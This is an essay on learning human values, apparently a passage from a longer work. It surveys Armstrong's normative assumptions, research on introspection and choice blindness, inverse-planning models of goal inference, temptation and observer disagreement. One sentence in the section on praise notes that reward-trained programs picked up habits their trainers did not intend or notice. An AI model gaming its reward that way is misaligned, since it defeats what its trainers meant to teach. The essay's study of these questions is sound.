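People lie, leave things out and misjudge themselves when they explain their actions. The first procedure Armstrong considered is meant to address this by collecting more testimony. The learner gathers many statements about values, such as "I offered $20 because I love Belgian chocolate". It also gathers statements about those statements, such as "I meant what I said about the chocolate" or "people who have just overpaid for something tend to praise it". It then fits a model to both sets, with a penalty for needless complexity, and treats the result as an account of what people value.

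A normative assumption is part of the definition of a person's reward, so Armstrong asked whether anyone would be comfortable defining human values by this procedure. He thought it would be somewhat useful but would probably fail badly in unusual cases.

Armstrong's main objection concerns the second set of statements, which he expected to be even less reliable than the first. Training the learner to discount lies and half-truths would require a database of known examples, and people would have to judge which statements belong in it. A man who wrongly believes that he is not racist will also say that his denial is honest. If other people label his statements instead, the learner is relying on their biases to assess his.

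Some kinds of false explanation are more serious than others. Labellers who don't know the speaker can often tell when someone is just being polite about an unwanted present, but they are much less help when everyone makes the same mistake. "I offered $20 because I love Belgian chocolate" sounds honest and sensible, so labellers who have never heard of anchoring will mark it as true.

### The same behaviour in three settings

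Armstrong's amendment gives the learner some categories before it sees any answers. The amendment starts from what people mean when they call behaviour irrational. Part of what they mean is that it breaks a rule of logic, such as the transitivity rule that Nielsen and Rehbeck tested. But Armstrong prefers cereal to curry on most mornings and curry to cereal at lunch, and nobody finds this inconsistent, because the time of day seems a good reason to want different food. People call a change of behaviour irrational when they think its cause should not have mattered, so a theory of rationality largely has to specify what is irrelevant.

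Armstrong illustrated this with three versions of the price experiment, two of them imaginary. The first is the original, with its irrelevant number. In the second, the seller either insults or compliments the buyer, and he was willing to bet that people would offer more after a compliment. In the third, the buyer also knows that the insult or compliment, and her decision, will be broadcast to the whole world.

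Suppose one buyer's offer rises from $10 to $20 in each version. Armstrong would call the first rise a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between. The offers are identical, so something else must explain these verdicts. He attributes them to narratives, the stories that people tell about themselves and each other. These stories contain a few complex emotions, like shame and joy, rather than many small separate preferences. A buyer who won't pay well after a public insult is protecting her dignity, which everyone understands as something a person can care about. But hardly anyone's story includes a fondness for sums close to the last number they heard. People treat such a small, isolated preference as a quirk or compulsion that they could lose without becoming someone else.

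The classroom experiment removes nearly everything that could support such a story. The setting is calm and formal, nobody insults anybody, and the number is unrelated to anything the buyer cares about. The only preference left is for the chocolates, so people attribute the number's effect to bias.

In the amended procedure, people first choose the main emotions and narratives they care about and train the learner to recognise them. The learner then studies people's statements, and their statements about statements. It uses these emotions and narratives to interpret the answers and to phrase its own questions, and people give feedback on its conclusions. The learner works out which answers are reliable, so people don't have to label them individually.

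Armstrong admitted that the labels for emotions are human answers too. He argued that all training data consists of human answers of some sort, and that people are better at drawing some distinctions than others. The amendment therefore helps only if people can recognise shame or pride more reliably than a true statement about values. He suspected, but did not test, that the amendment would make the learner less likely to arrive at something pathological. He also conceded that the account was vague, and that people from different cultures would resolve the same cases differently.

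One reader supported the basic idea with the example of a money pump, a cycle of trades that each look acceptable to a person but together leave her poorer. Economists often use money pumps to prove that someone is irrational. But a person who enjoyed the trades could sensibly pay for the pleasure, as she might pay for a film. Calling her irrational also requires the claim that people do not care about such pleasures, which has to come from psychology.

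A learner can use people's narratives to judge whether a given influence counts as a reason, but not to find out which influence was at work. If the student heard a high number and sincerely explains her $20 by her love of chocolate, a learner that believes her will infer a legitimate reason and miss the anchoring. The procedure works only if people know, at least roughly, what moved them.

### Reasons for preferring identical stockings

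Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. On this view, people explain their actions by looking for a plausible cause, and they are right when that cause happens to be the real one.

In the most famous of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

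In a less famous study that bears directly on anchoring, sixty students guessed how the average student would behave in three experiments. Some of them first learned how one particular participant had behaved. This example pulled their guesses strongly toward that participant's behavior in some experiments and had no effect in others, but they reported relying on it moderately in all of them. A learner that used their reports to correct for anchoring would correct too little where the effect was strong and correct for a nonexistent bias where there was none.

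Explanations can also mislead a learner about what people want. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly. Those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them like him less. But the accent was the same in both versions, so it was their dislike of him that had made the accent irritating. A learner that believed them would conclude they care about accents.

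Consulting other people would not have exposed these mistakes. In another study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the effect the others wrongly reported, as we would expect if both groups were relying on the same theory about what makes writing moving. This result also strengthens Armstrong's objection to the database of lies, because labellers who share a speaker's theory will confirm her mistakes.

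Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and others may have been right that something else mattered more to them. Nisbett and Wilson also asked their questions seconds or minutes after the choice, so the studies don't rule out that people could observe their own thinking in other conditions, for instance if someone alerted them beforehand.

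*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study. It says that introspection is about the process of deciding, while the sceptics fault people for not reporting the psychological causes of that process. A shopper who says she took the last pair because it felt softest may be describing her deliberation accurately, even though she does not know why that pair felt softest.

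This distinction is useful for a value learner. The shopper's explanation is fair evidence that she wants soft stockings, which is part of her reward function, but poor evidence of how position influenced her choice, which is part of her planner. A learner could infer her preference for softness from what she says and measure the effect of position by rearranging the stockings. But people's explanations can also be wrong about their reward functions, as when the unfriendly teacher's students gave a false explanation of what they disliked.

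### Reasons for choices that people never made

Nisbett and Wilson's article became one of the most cited in its field, but Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no research programme had continued its work, and they offered their own experiments as a way to do so. In the first, published a year earlier in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), people were asked to choose the more attractive of two faces and then explain the choice. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected.

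According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs and had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. They reported only 13 percent of the swaps. In most of the other cases, they gave reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down. Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness.

People's explanations would seem to carry little information if they can explain a choice they never made as readily as one they did. But how often people object to a swap depends heavily on the experiment. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* altered people's ratings of how sympathetic they found something, and participants detected 40.5 percent of 264 manipulations. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerised version in Singapore, came close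 to the original result: participants reported 16.9 percent of swaps on the spot. When the experimenters asked afterwards whether there had been any problems, the share of participants who had mentioned a swap at some point rose from 37.5 to 75 percent.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) investigated whether people notice swaps but keep quiet about them. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped the chosen picture eight times. Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards the experimenters explained the trick, showed them all the pairs and asked which ones the computer had swapped. Participants identified 83 percent of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened more at those swaps than at pictures they had really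 chosen.

The second experiment used black-and-white faces, like the original experiment, and gave a less clear result. Its 23 participants reported 60 percent of the swaps at the time but later identified only 29 percent of the rest. Their pupils widened even at swaps they neither reported nor remembered. Grassi and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. That is plausible, but some people may have missed the change altogether. A memory test given after the trick was revealed may also count some correct guesses as memories. People may behave differently with an experimenter holding a deck of photographs than with a computer, which they can suspect of a fault.

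People's explanations can be misleading even if they know their own preferences. Ten people in the first experiment never mentioned a swap. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. If these reports are accurate, they knew what they preferred and argued for the opposite because the task seemed to require it. A learner that took their reasons at face value would infer the wrong preferences, though it might have learned the right ones by asking whether this was the picture they had chosen.

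### Reports that match people's choices

More encouraging evidence comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They gave people 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described in a table by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. One standard model of such choices gives each home a value

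V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each x is the home's score on one attribute and each w is the weight that the person puts on that attribute. The person chooses the home with the higher V.

Many people simplify the decision. Some decide based on a single attribute, some give equal weight to every attribute they care about, and some count the attributes on which each home is better, ignoring by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted models of all these methods to each person's choices and found that only 40 percent of people used the full formula. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were.

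After choosing, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. The average correlation for an individual was .80 in one study of homes and .86 in another. In a third study, where people chose between real films and then had to watch a trailer for one of their choices, it was .57. Some participants had used only one attribute, which made their weights easy to report. Leaving them out lowered the averages only slightly, to .75, .82 and .52. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly said which of the three simplifications they had used, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing.

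These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the correlation. The average prediction was .44, and only three people guessed as high as .80.

To test whether participants were only inferring from their own choices, as an outsider might, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were about .63 for homes and .32 for films, well below the participants' own. Introspection is the natural explanation. People might also have drawn on memories of past decisions, but that seems less likely because participants with more experience of renting homes or choosing films did no better.

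The conditions favoured self-knowledge, because the attributes were set out in a table and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Real decisions rarely come in this form, and people making decisions about others may prefer not to know what influenced them. Participants' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and their ratings of their own insight did not predict it. A learner therefore cannot identify the people who report their reasons accurately by asking how sure they feel.

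A student thesis found much less awareness. Farber (2026) gave 471 people 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes. Only 12.9 percent ranked first the attribute that seemed to have mattered most in their choices, when picking at random would give about 11 percent. But 27 choices are few for estimating how much each of nine attributes mattered, and Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that they needed as many as 100 choices. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from estimation errors rather than people's ignorance of their own reasons.

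Judgements about whole items also predict choices less well than one might expect. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* describes a food experiment in which people chose the item they had rated more highly in only 64 percent of trials. One explanation is that people work out each snack's value when they choose, rather than looking up a stored one, and that the result depends on what they are comparing it with. If so, a rating could be honest and still differ from the value behind a later choice.

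People's accurate reports are mostly about influences that are noticeable and plausible, as Nisbett and Wilson themselves predicted. The attributes in the rental study were visible, for example, and participants had good reason to expect them to matter. The mistaken reports mostly involve things people don't think of as reasons, such as position on a shop counter or one stranger's behaviour. A learner can therefore put a fair amount of trust in a statement like "size mattered more to me than the kitchen", especially when the speaker has made many such choices. It should put almost none in "the number had no effect on me", and little in explanations of a single choice between similar, unimportant things. People are harder to fool when the subject matters to them. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85 percent of swaps,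 and another in which adults answering questions about their own misdeeds, such as cheating in exams, noticed nearly all the swaps.

Someone can accurately report how much weight they give a factor without saying how much weight they think it should have. The rental study compared what people said with a pattern in their choices, and that pattern is part of their policy. A tenant who always chooses a flat by its kitchen may report this accurately and also think it foolish, since she never cooks. The researchers asked participants which methods they thought people should use for these choices, but did not analyse the answers in this article. A value learner would need those answers as well as the weights.

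### What a speaker is trying to do

People also have aims when they explain themselves to others. The participants who defended pictures they had not chosen were trying to be good subjects, and an applicant explaining why she left her last job is trying to get hired. To learn from either explanation, a listener has to consider why the speaker chose those words.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, made a similar argument about praise and punishment. They concluded that feedback works best when the learner treats it as a message about the value of an action rather than as a reward. Psychologists had often assumed that people learn from praise and scolding as they learn from honey and bee stings, by repeating what feels good and avoiding what hurts. In one of the article's examples, a mentor praises Allen for writing short, clear sentences. If praise worked like honey,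 Allen would drop the habit once his mentor stopped reading his work, as a forager stops walking down a path that no longer leads to honey. But he keeps writing that way because he took the praise as information about good writing.

When people used reward and punishment to train programs designed to maximise reward, the programs often unlearned what they already knew or picked up habits that their trainers had not intended and did not notice. The trainers used rewards to communicate, but the programs treated the rewards as the goal.

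The same idea can be applied to explanations in a small example that combines words with choices. A woman rents a flat that is close to both a library and a pub. Her choice fits either reason equally well, so a learner that sees only the choice gives each reason a probability of one half. She then says that she took the flat for the library. Suppose there is a probability q that she is trying to inform her listener, in which case she gives the true reason. Otherwise she is trying to impress and says "the library" whatever the truth is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the library was her real reason is

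½ / (½ + ½(1 − q)) = 1 / (2 − q).

If q is 0.8, this comes to 83 percent. If q is 0.2, perhaps because she is talking to a librarian she admires, it is only 56 percent, and the learner has found out very little from her answer. If she had said "the pub", the learner could have been certain, because in this example only someone trying to inform would say that. An unflattering explanation can therefore be stronger evidence than a flattering one.

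Further choices can help to estimate q. Suppose she later has to choose between a flat near a library and one near a pub. If she takes the one near the library, the learner has more reason to believe what she says about herself. If she takes the one near the pub, she may have been showing off when she talked about the library, in which case the pub belongs in her reward function. Or she may have meant what she said and be giving in to a temptation she would rather resist, in which case her choice is a mistake. Her words and choices fit both explanations, so the learner needs a normative assumption about when to believe her over her behaviour.

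### Catching lies about values

In *Using lying to detect human values*, a short 2018 blog post, Armstrong suggested a way to test whether people are sincere without asking them to vouch for each other. Most people have seen someone claim a value he plainly does not hold and give himself away by grimacing or hesitating. Armstrong asked why such lies should be difficult if no amount of observation can establish what a person values, since there would then be nothing to check the claim against.

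His answer is that people carry a model of their own values, and that we use this model to define those values. Claims about values therefore feel to the speaker like claims about facts, and lying about either produces the same signs. This suggests training a machine to detect lies about factual matters, then giving it a large collection of statements about morals, values and preferences to see which ones it flags. The normative assumption is that lying about values resembles lying about facts.

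This partly avoids the objection to the database of lies. An experimenter can check whether a man has a coin in his pocket, so the training labels need not rest on anyone's opinion of his honesty. Human judgement comes in later, with the assumption that what the machine learned about coins also applies to values.

A lie detector would need much clearer signs than some that researchers have measured. In the choice-blindness experiments by Grassi and colleagues, pupil size distinguished swapped pictures from genuine ones in 61 to 66 percent of trials, but it could not predict whether the person would report the swap. Pupil size was a sign of surprise in these experiments, and a lie detector could also use other evidence, such as hesitation or tone of voice. But error rates like these would be far too high for judging individual statements.

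A reader of the post commented that, in their experience, most people who claim a value they obviously lack sincerely believe they have it. They think that they are kind or that they love animals, and they do not notice how often they act otherwise. These people would pass a lie detector test, and so would the shoppers who believed that position had nothing to do with their choice of stockings.

The reader suggested asking for comparisons. People can easily believe that they value animals, because saying so commits them to almost nothing. Someone who says "I value animals more than economic growth" is naming something she would have to give up. Her statement is also closer to the reports that people made so accurately in the rental study, which concerned how much one thing mattered to them relative to another.

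## Do people agree about what others want, and does agreement make them right?

People who hear about the student's $20 chocolates usually conclude, without asking her, that the number misled her. Armstrong proposed that a learner could treat such judgements as evidence. In the blog post *Humans interpreting humans*, he listed three statements that he expected most people to accept: somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you; a drunk person is less rational about long-term plans; and somebody close to you who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. He expected the angry, drunk or trusting person to agree as well.

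No observer could have derived these statements from behaviour alone, since behaviour fits every reward function. The man who throws the punch might be calm and just enjoy turning red and hitting people. Hardly anyone takes this possibility seriously, even without seeing a scan of his brain. The statement about drunkenness is useful in a different way, because it concerns the planner. Someone who accepts it will give less weight to what a friend does after six beers when working out what that friend wants from life.

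### Why people's judgements tend to match

Armstrong explains this agreement by arguing that people use the same type of mental machinery to assess one another, and that each person tends to assess others with the machinery she uses on herself. A woman's view of herself should therefore largely match her neighbour's view of her, and her view of the neighbour should largely match the neighbour's own. Armstrong turns this into a normative assumption that if G and H are both human, G's model of H's preferences and rationality is informative about H's preferences and rationality.

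Suppose a reader imagines seeing the number 88 and then offering $20 for the chocolates. He would call the number's influence on him a mistake, so he calls it a mistake in the student. If her mind works like his, she would agree once someone showed her the effect. His judgement of her in effect predicts her judgement of herself, and he can make it even if she never notices the bias. Such judgements can therefore catch errors that the regret assumption misses because people don't detect them in themselves. They also show a limit to Armstrong's claim. Because of the bias blind spot, people sometimes assess themselves differently from how they assess others, and in those cases the learner may do better to believe what others say about them.

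The assumption covers only humans. Armstrong had earlier described an agent that makes the same offers as the student because it really prefers sums close to the last number it saw. He agreed that this preference looks ridiculous, but only if we think of the agent as human. A non-human agent might have it, or might even have its internal wiring reversed, and human intuitions about such an agent would be of little use.

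A reader of *Humans interpreting humans* found some hope in the argument that people evolved to display their goals and predict each other's, so human goals should come in a form that another agent can reconstruct. But the reader worried that what people recognise as goals may be only signals. Two people can agree that a man is angry, while an outsider cannot tell whether the outburst is a friend's passing tantrum, a performance or a threat to kill.

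### Working backwards from actions

A learner that copied people's method would need to know what the method is. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that an observer assumes people pursue their goals more or less efficiently, and then runs this assumption backwards. In the notation used so far, the rule is

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R).

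P(R) is how likely the observer thought each reward function R was before seeing the actions. P(actions | R) is how likely someone with reward function R would be to act this way, which depends on the planner.

Suppose a dot sits to the left of a wall, with goal A in the top right corner of the room and goal B in the bottom right. The wall has a gap in it. Going round the wall takes 10 steps to either goal, while going through the gap takes 11 steps to A but only 8 to B. The observer assumes that the dot prefers short routes but sometimes slips, so that the probability of each route is proportional to e^(−β × length). A high β means few slips. (Baker and his co-authors' model applies a rule like this to each step, but whole routes keep the arithmetic short.)

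With β = 1, a dot heading for A goes round the wall with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. A dot heading for B does so with probability 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.12. If the observer thought the goals equally likely and then sees the dot go round,

P(A | round) = (0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.86.

Without the gap, the dot would have had to take the long way around, whatever its goal, and the probability of A would have stayed at one half. The observer learns about the goal because the dot could have taken the shortcut and did not.

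The answer depends on β. With β = 0.2, a clumsier dot, the probability of A is only 0.58. With β = −1, a dot that prefers the longer route, B becomes the likelier goal at 0.77. Bayes' rule does not determine which value to use, and watching the dot for longer could not rule out a planner and rewards that are both reversed. Inferring A therefore depends on the assumption that agents are roughly efficient, which people already hold before they watch the dot.

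### Dots, aliens and food trucks

To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of dots moving through simple mazes and told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each of three marked goals was. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path, then judged which goal the alien had had at an earlier point.

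The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of four models. Three work backwards from a planner but allow different kinds of goal. The fourth is a rule of thumb that the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards. The table gives each model's correlation with people's ratings.

| What the model assumes | Judging as the path unfolds | Judging an earlier moment |
|---|---|---|
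| One fixed goal | .82 | .57 |
| A goal that occasionally changes | .97 | .95 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a subgoal on the way | .93 | .58 |
| The goal is whatever the alien last moved towards | .96 | .91 |

The model with changing goals did best, but the rule of thumb came close, so high correlations alone do not show that people invert a planner. Better evidence comes from the few trials in which their predictions differ sharply. In some of these, the alien's latest steps pointed equally towards A and B, but earlier it had gone round a wall even though a gap offered a shortcut to B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the rule of thumb, which uses only the last step, predicted about equal ratings.

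People also have to work out what others believe. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) used scenes in which a hungry man leaves his office to find lunch. He sees a Korean food truck nearby, walks past it, looks round the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had hoped to find the Mexican truck round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

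The model reproduces this by assuming that the man sees only what is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs sensibly and prefers not to walk further than necessary. Across 73 scenes, its correlation with the average ratings of 16 people was .91 for desires and .78 for beliefs. When the researchers changed the model so that the man always knew where the trucks were, the correlation for desires fell to .72 and the correlation for beliefs vanished. Removing his preference for shorter walks had a similar effect. A rule based only on the direction of his movement matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model (.77) but did worse on desires (.62).

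In a second experiment, observers knew what the man liked but could not see where three food carts stood, and had to infer the carts' locations from his search. The full model again came close to their judgements (.91), while the movement rule was much further off (.61). This result is harder to explain as a habit of associating movement with desire, because nobody asked the observers about his mind.

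Both studies measured whether a model agrees with people's ratings, averaged over small groups. They could not measure whether people were right, because a triangle on a screen has no desires. The studies also show how freely people use their theory of mind. Participants in the maze study applied it to aliens, whose psychology they had no reason to know.

### Human judgement inside the model

Armstrong ends *Humans interpreting humans* by warning that researchers in studies of this kind often apply the shared theory of mind without saying so. They choose the scenarios and adjust the formal model until the agent seems human. For example, they might assume that agents are nearly rational when they have few actions to choose from but not when they have many. With enough settings to adjust, researchers can easily find some that produce human-looking behaviour.

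Researchers who tune a model of the planner until its conclusions look right are projecting their own assessments of human rationality onto the agent. Armstrong had no objection to this as long as they admit it. An engineer who tunes an image-recognition program can check whether a photograph really contains a cat, but nobody has a collection of people's true preferences to check a model of the planner against.

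The food truck study shows two places where such assessments can enter. Baker and colleagues generated 78 scenes and left five out of the analysis because the behaviour did not fit their assumption of rational agency. They also chose the β that best fitted the participants' judgements. They reported both decisions, and both make sense in a study of how people attribute desires. But if an engineer used the finished model to infer what real people want, its estimate of how often people slip would come from observers' opinions about slips. The model also would not have been shown to work on behaviour that looks irrational, where a value learner most needs help.

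### Alice and the doughnuts

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) extended the method to people with a systematic bias. One of its examples is a man who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes he could quit. A model that treats mistakes as random could predict his behaviour very well and still infer that he values smoking.

Their main bias is a kind of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. The agent divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures the agent's impatience. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110 / 2 = 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 is worth 100 / 31 = 3.23 and the $110 is worth 110 / 32 = 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the agent changes its mind and takes the $100.

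In one scene, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. She stops and eats a doughnut. If she had wanted one from the start, she could have gone to another branch closer to where she started. Under the model, either her choices are very noisy or she preferred the café when she set out and did not foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but knows herself better, and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

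Evans and colleagues then asked 120 people to rate explanations of these two walks. Participants in a pilot study had often given these explanations in their own words. The raters gave the highest scores to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and Beth had avoided it. Explanations based on a wish for variety, or on Alice preferring doughnuts, scored lower. However, the raters had seen two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café, which made temptation a natural reading.

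In another example, an agent eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model that leaves out temptation implies that the agent prefers doughnuts and that the café visit was noise. The model that includes temptation gives a probability of 0.59, only slightly above one half, that the agent prefers the café despite going there less often.

Unlike the researchers Armstrong warned about, Evans and colleagues openly stated their assumption. They used human judges as the standard because they took people to be experts at inferring preferences in simple, familiar situations. They also made a normative choice by defining Alice's preferences as the values she assigns before discounting. This definition gives priority to the plan she made at a distance over the choice she made at the shop door. One could argue instead that she overrates salad when it is far away and finds out what she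 likes when she smells the doughnuts.

Most people would favour the plan. But in this experiment many people would also recommend the café to her, so observers may have favoured it because she had planned to go there or because they approve of eating vegetables. A story in which someone sets out for doughnuts but is tempted into having a salad instead would distinguish between these explanations.

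### Inferring values from other values

All these methods start from something a person did. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, pointed out that people care about far more than they ever get to act on. For example, he has never run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he would rather not have one there. A machine that can affect many things would need to know his attitude to all of them, including disasters that have never happened.

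Statistics about other people can fill some of these gaps. A music service can use what similar listeners enjoy to guess whether someone will like an unfamiliar band. But many values depend on a person's own circumstances, for which there may be no comparable cases, and there are no statistics on unprecedented events.

De Font-Reaulx answers that a person's values are connected. Someone who knows nothing about Emmanuel Macron's cousin can still be confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health, which he almost certainly values. People explain an action by the goal it serves, and they can explain many values the same way, as means to something the person values more. A learner could therefore use the method of Baker and his co-authors to infer values from other values as well as from actions.

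He gives a formula for this. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value, r(o), plus its effect on everything else the person cares about. In the simplest case only one other thing, x, is at stake, and

V(o) = r(o) + [expected value of x if o happens] − [expected value of x if o does not happen].

His example is Miriam, who values being vaccinated against flu because she does not want flu. To use invented numbers, having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 5 percent with the vaccine and 20 percent without, and the injection itself is worth −3 because it hurts. Then V(vaccinated) = −3 + (−5) − (−20) = 12, so she will want the vaccine. If she believed she was immune, the two expected values would be equal and only the pain of the injection would count, so V would be −3. A learner that knows how she feels about flu can work out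 either answer without observing her choices about vaccination.

The learner can also reason in reverse. If Miriam gets vaccinated, it can infer that she values the vaccine, and then that she wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx thinks ordinary utility functions obscure the second step, because they record how much she values being vaccinated but not why. A learner that knew only how much she values it might mistakenly conclude that she values the injection for its own sake.

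His method makes the preference for matching numbers look even stranger. Nothing else the student wants seems to depend on it, so the learner would have to give it intrinsic value with no other support. But a learner has reason to avoid this only if it already assumes that such isolated preferences are rare in humans. The scorpion example relies on a similar assumption, since we are confident about Macron's cousin because he is human. The method extends the shared theory of mind to new cases but still depends on it.

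De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should serve a preference that rests on a false belief, or the preference the person would have if he knew the facts. For example, a person may value smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. In Miriam's case, suppose she wrongly believes that the vaccine raises her chance of flu to 40 percent. The formula then gives −3 − 40 + 20 = −23. This correctly describes what she wants now, but a machine that kept her away from the vaccine would leave her more likely to get the illness she is trying to avoid.

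### When many observers share one method

Agreement between observers usually strengthens a conclusion. Suppose each of three witnesses has an 80 percent chance of being right about a question with two possible answers, both equally likely beforehand. If the witnesses are independent and all give the same answer, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If all three rely on one shared source, the odds are only 4 to 1, because the second and third witnesses add no information.

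Armstrong's argument implies that observers are close to the second case. They agree because they use the same mental machinery, so a thousand people who call the student's offer a mistake may provide little more evidence than one. The shared machinery does make each observer's verdict a good guide to what the student herself would say, but it doesn't protect anyone against an error it builds into every verdict, including hers.

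Some of these errors concern plain facts. In Nisbett and Wilson's study of the Updike passage, for example, readers and outsiders agreed about the effect of describing the crib, and both were wrong. A learner can catch such errors by experiment. It can also check whether the desires people attribute to someone predict what she does next. But no experiment will show whether Alice's plan or her doughnut better represents what she values. On questions like that, the learner has to rely on observers' verdicts or some other normative assumption.

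### Observers who disagree

Armstrong concedes that people's models of each other vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one individual. How much this matters depends partly on where the models come from. He attributes the mental abilities behind these models that people share to natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* describes this view and several rivals. In one of them, children learn theory of mind from their culture, much as they learn to read, and it may not be the same everywhere.

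The best-known evidence of cultural difference is a 1984 study by Joan Miller. She asked Americans in Chicago and Hindus in Mysore, in southern India, to describe good and bad things people they knew had done and to explain why those people had done them. American adults more often mentioned the person's character, while Indian adults more often mentioned the circumstances, including the person's duties and relationships. Young children in the two countries differed much less, which suggests people learn these habits as they grow up.

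For a value learner, the two kinds of explanation lead to different reward functions. Suppose a man leaves an injured friend at a hospital and hurries to work. An observer who calls him selfish is describing what he wants, while one who says his employer was waiting is describing his situation, which leaves open how much he cares about his friend. Both explanations may predict equally well that he will go to work tomorrow. The learner could prefer judges from the man's own culture, on the assumption that their minds work more like his, but people within one culture disagree too.

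Research on the "true self", the part of a person that people regard as who he really is, shows one reason people disagree about what others want. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe described to participants a man who believed homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to other men. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to think the attraction reflected his true self. Participants also tended to think that someone revealed his true self by changing for the better, but not by changing for the worse. Since people disagree about what counts as better, they disagree about who someone really is.

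This seems to me a more serious problem for Armstrong's assumption than cultural difference. The liberal and the conservative can agree about everything the man does, feels and believes, but disagree about which part is his value and which part interferes with it, which is the question the learner relies on them to answer. Each attributes to him a value they approve of. Where nearly everyone has the same opinion, their agreement will look like insight into the person, and a learner that relies on it will replace his values with the majority's.

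Armstrong's assumption still holds in a weaker form, because it requires only that other people's models be informative. A learner could record what each observer approves of and give less weight to attributions that match the observer's own values too closely. It could give more weight to a conservative who says that the man's attraction is part of who he is, since she is not just attributing her own values to him. The same reasoning made an unflattering explanation more credible than a flattering one.

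Observers can also fail because they are unlike the person they are observing. For decades, psychologists studied the trouble autistic people have reading other people's minds. Later work studied the trouble non-autistic people have reading autistic people, which is part of what the sociologist Damian Milton called the double empathy problem. Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues showed non-autistic people silent videos of someone reacting to an event, such as a joke or a compliment. The viewers were generally worse at working out what had happened when the person in the video was autistic. Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic people to act out mental states by moving two triangles, and non-autistic viewers had more difficulty interpreting the animations made by autistic people.

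These results fit Armstrong's explanation but count against a broad reading of his assumption. If people model each other accurately because their minds work in similar ways, they should be less accurate about people whose minds work differently. Knowing that G is human is therefore not enough to establish that G is a good judge of H. A learner that pooled everyone's opinions would be least accurate about people whose minds differ from the majority's, and the pooled opinions would not reveal this because most observers would agree. For these people, the learner should rely more on their own explanations and on judges who resemble them.

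### Attributions that change people

So far, the observer has been trying to discover what is already in someone's mind. In *Mind-making practices*, McGeer (2015) argues that this misses the main purpose of attributing desires and beliefs. People learn to think and act in ways that others can understand, and they correct each other when someone fails to.

McGeer uses chess as her model. A beginner learns the rules and gradually shapes her thinking to fit them. As she improves, she can see what other players are trying to do, because they have shaped their thinking in the same way. If her opponent makes a nonsensical move, she assumes that one of them has made a mistake and asks about it, rather than inventing a theory of the strange rules he might be following. In McGeer's view, people treat puzzling behaviour the same way. They ask for an explanation or an excuse, and if neither is good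 enough, they expect the other person to change.

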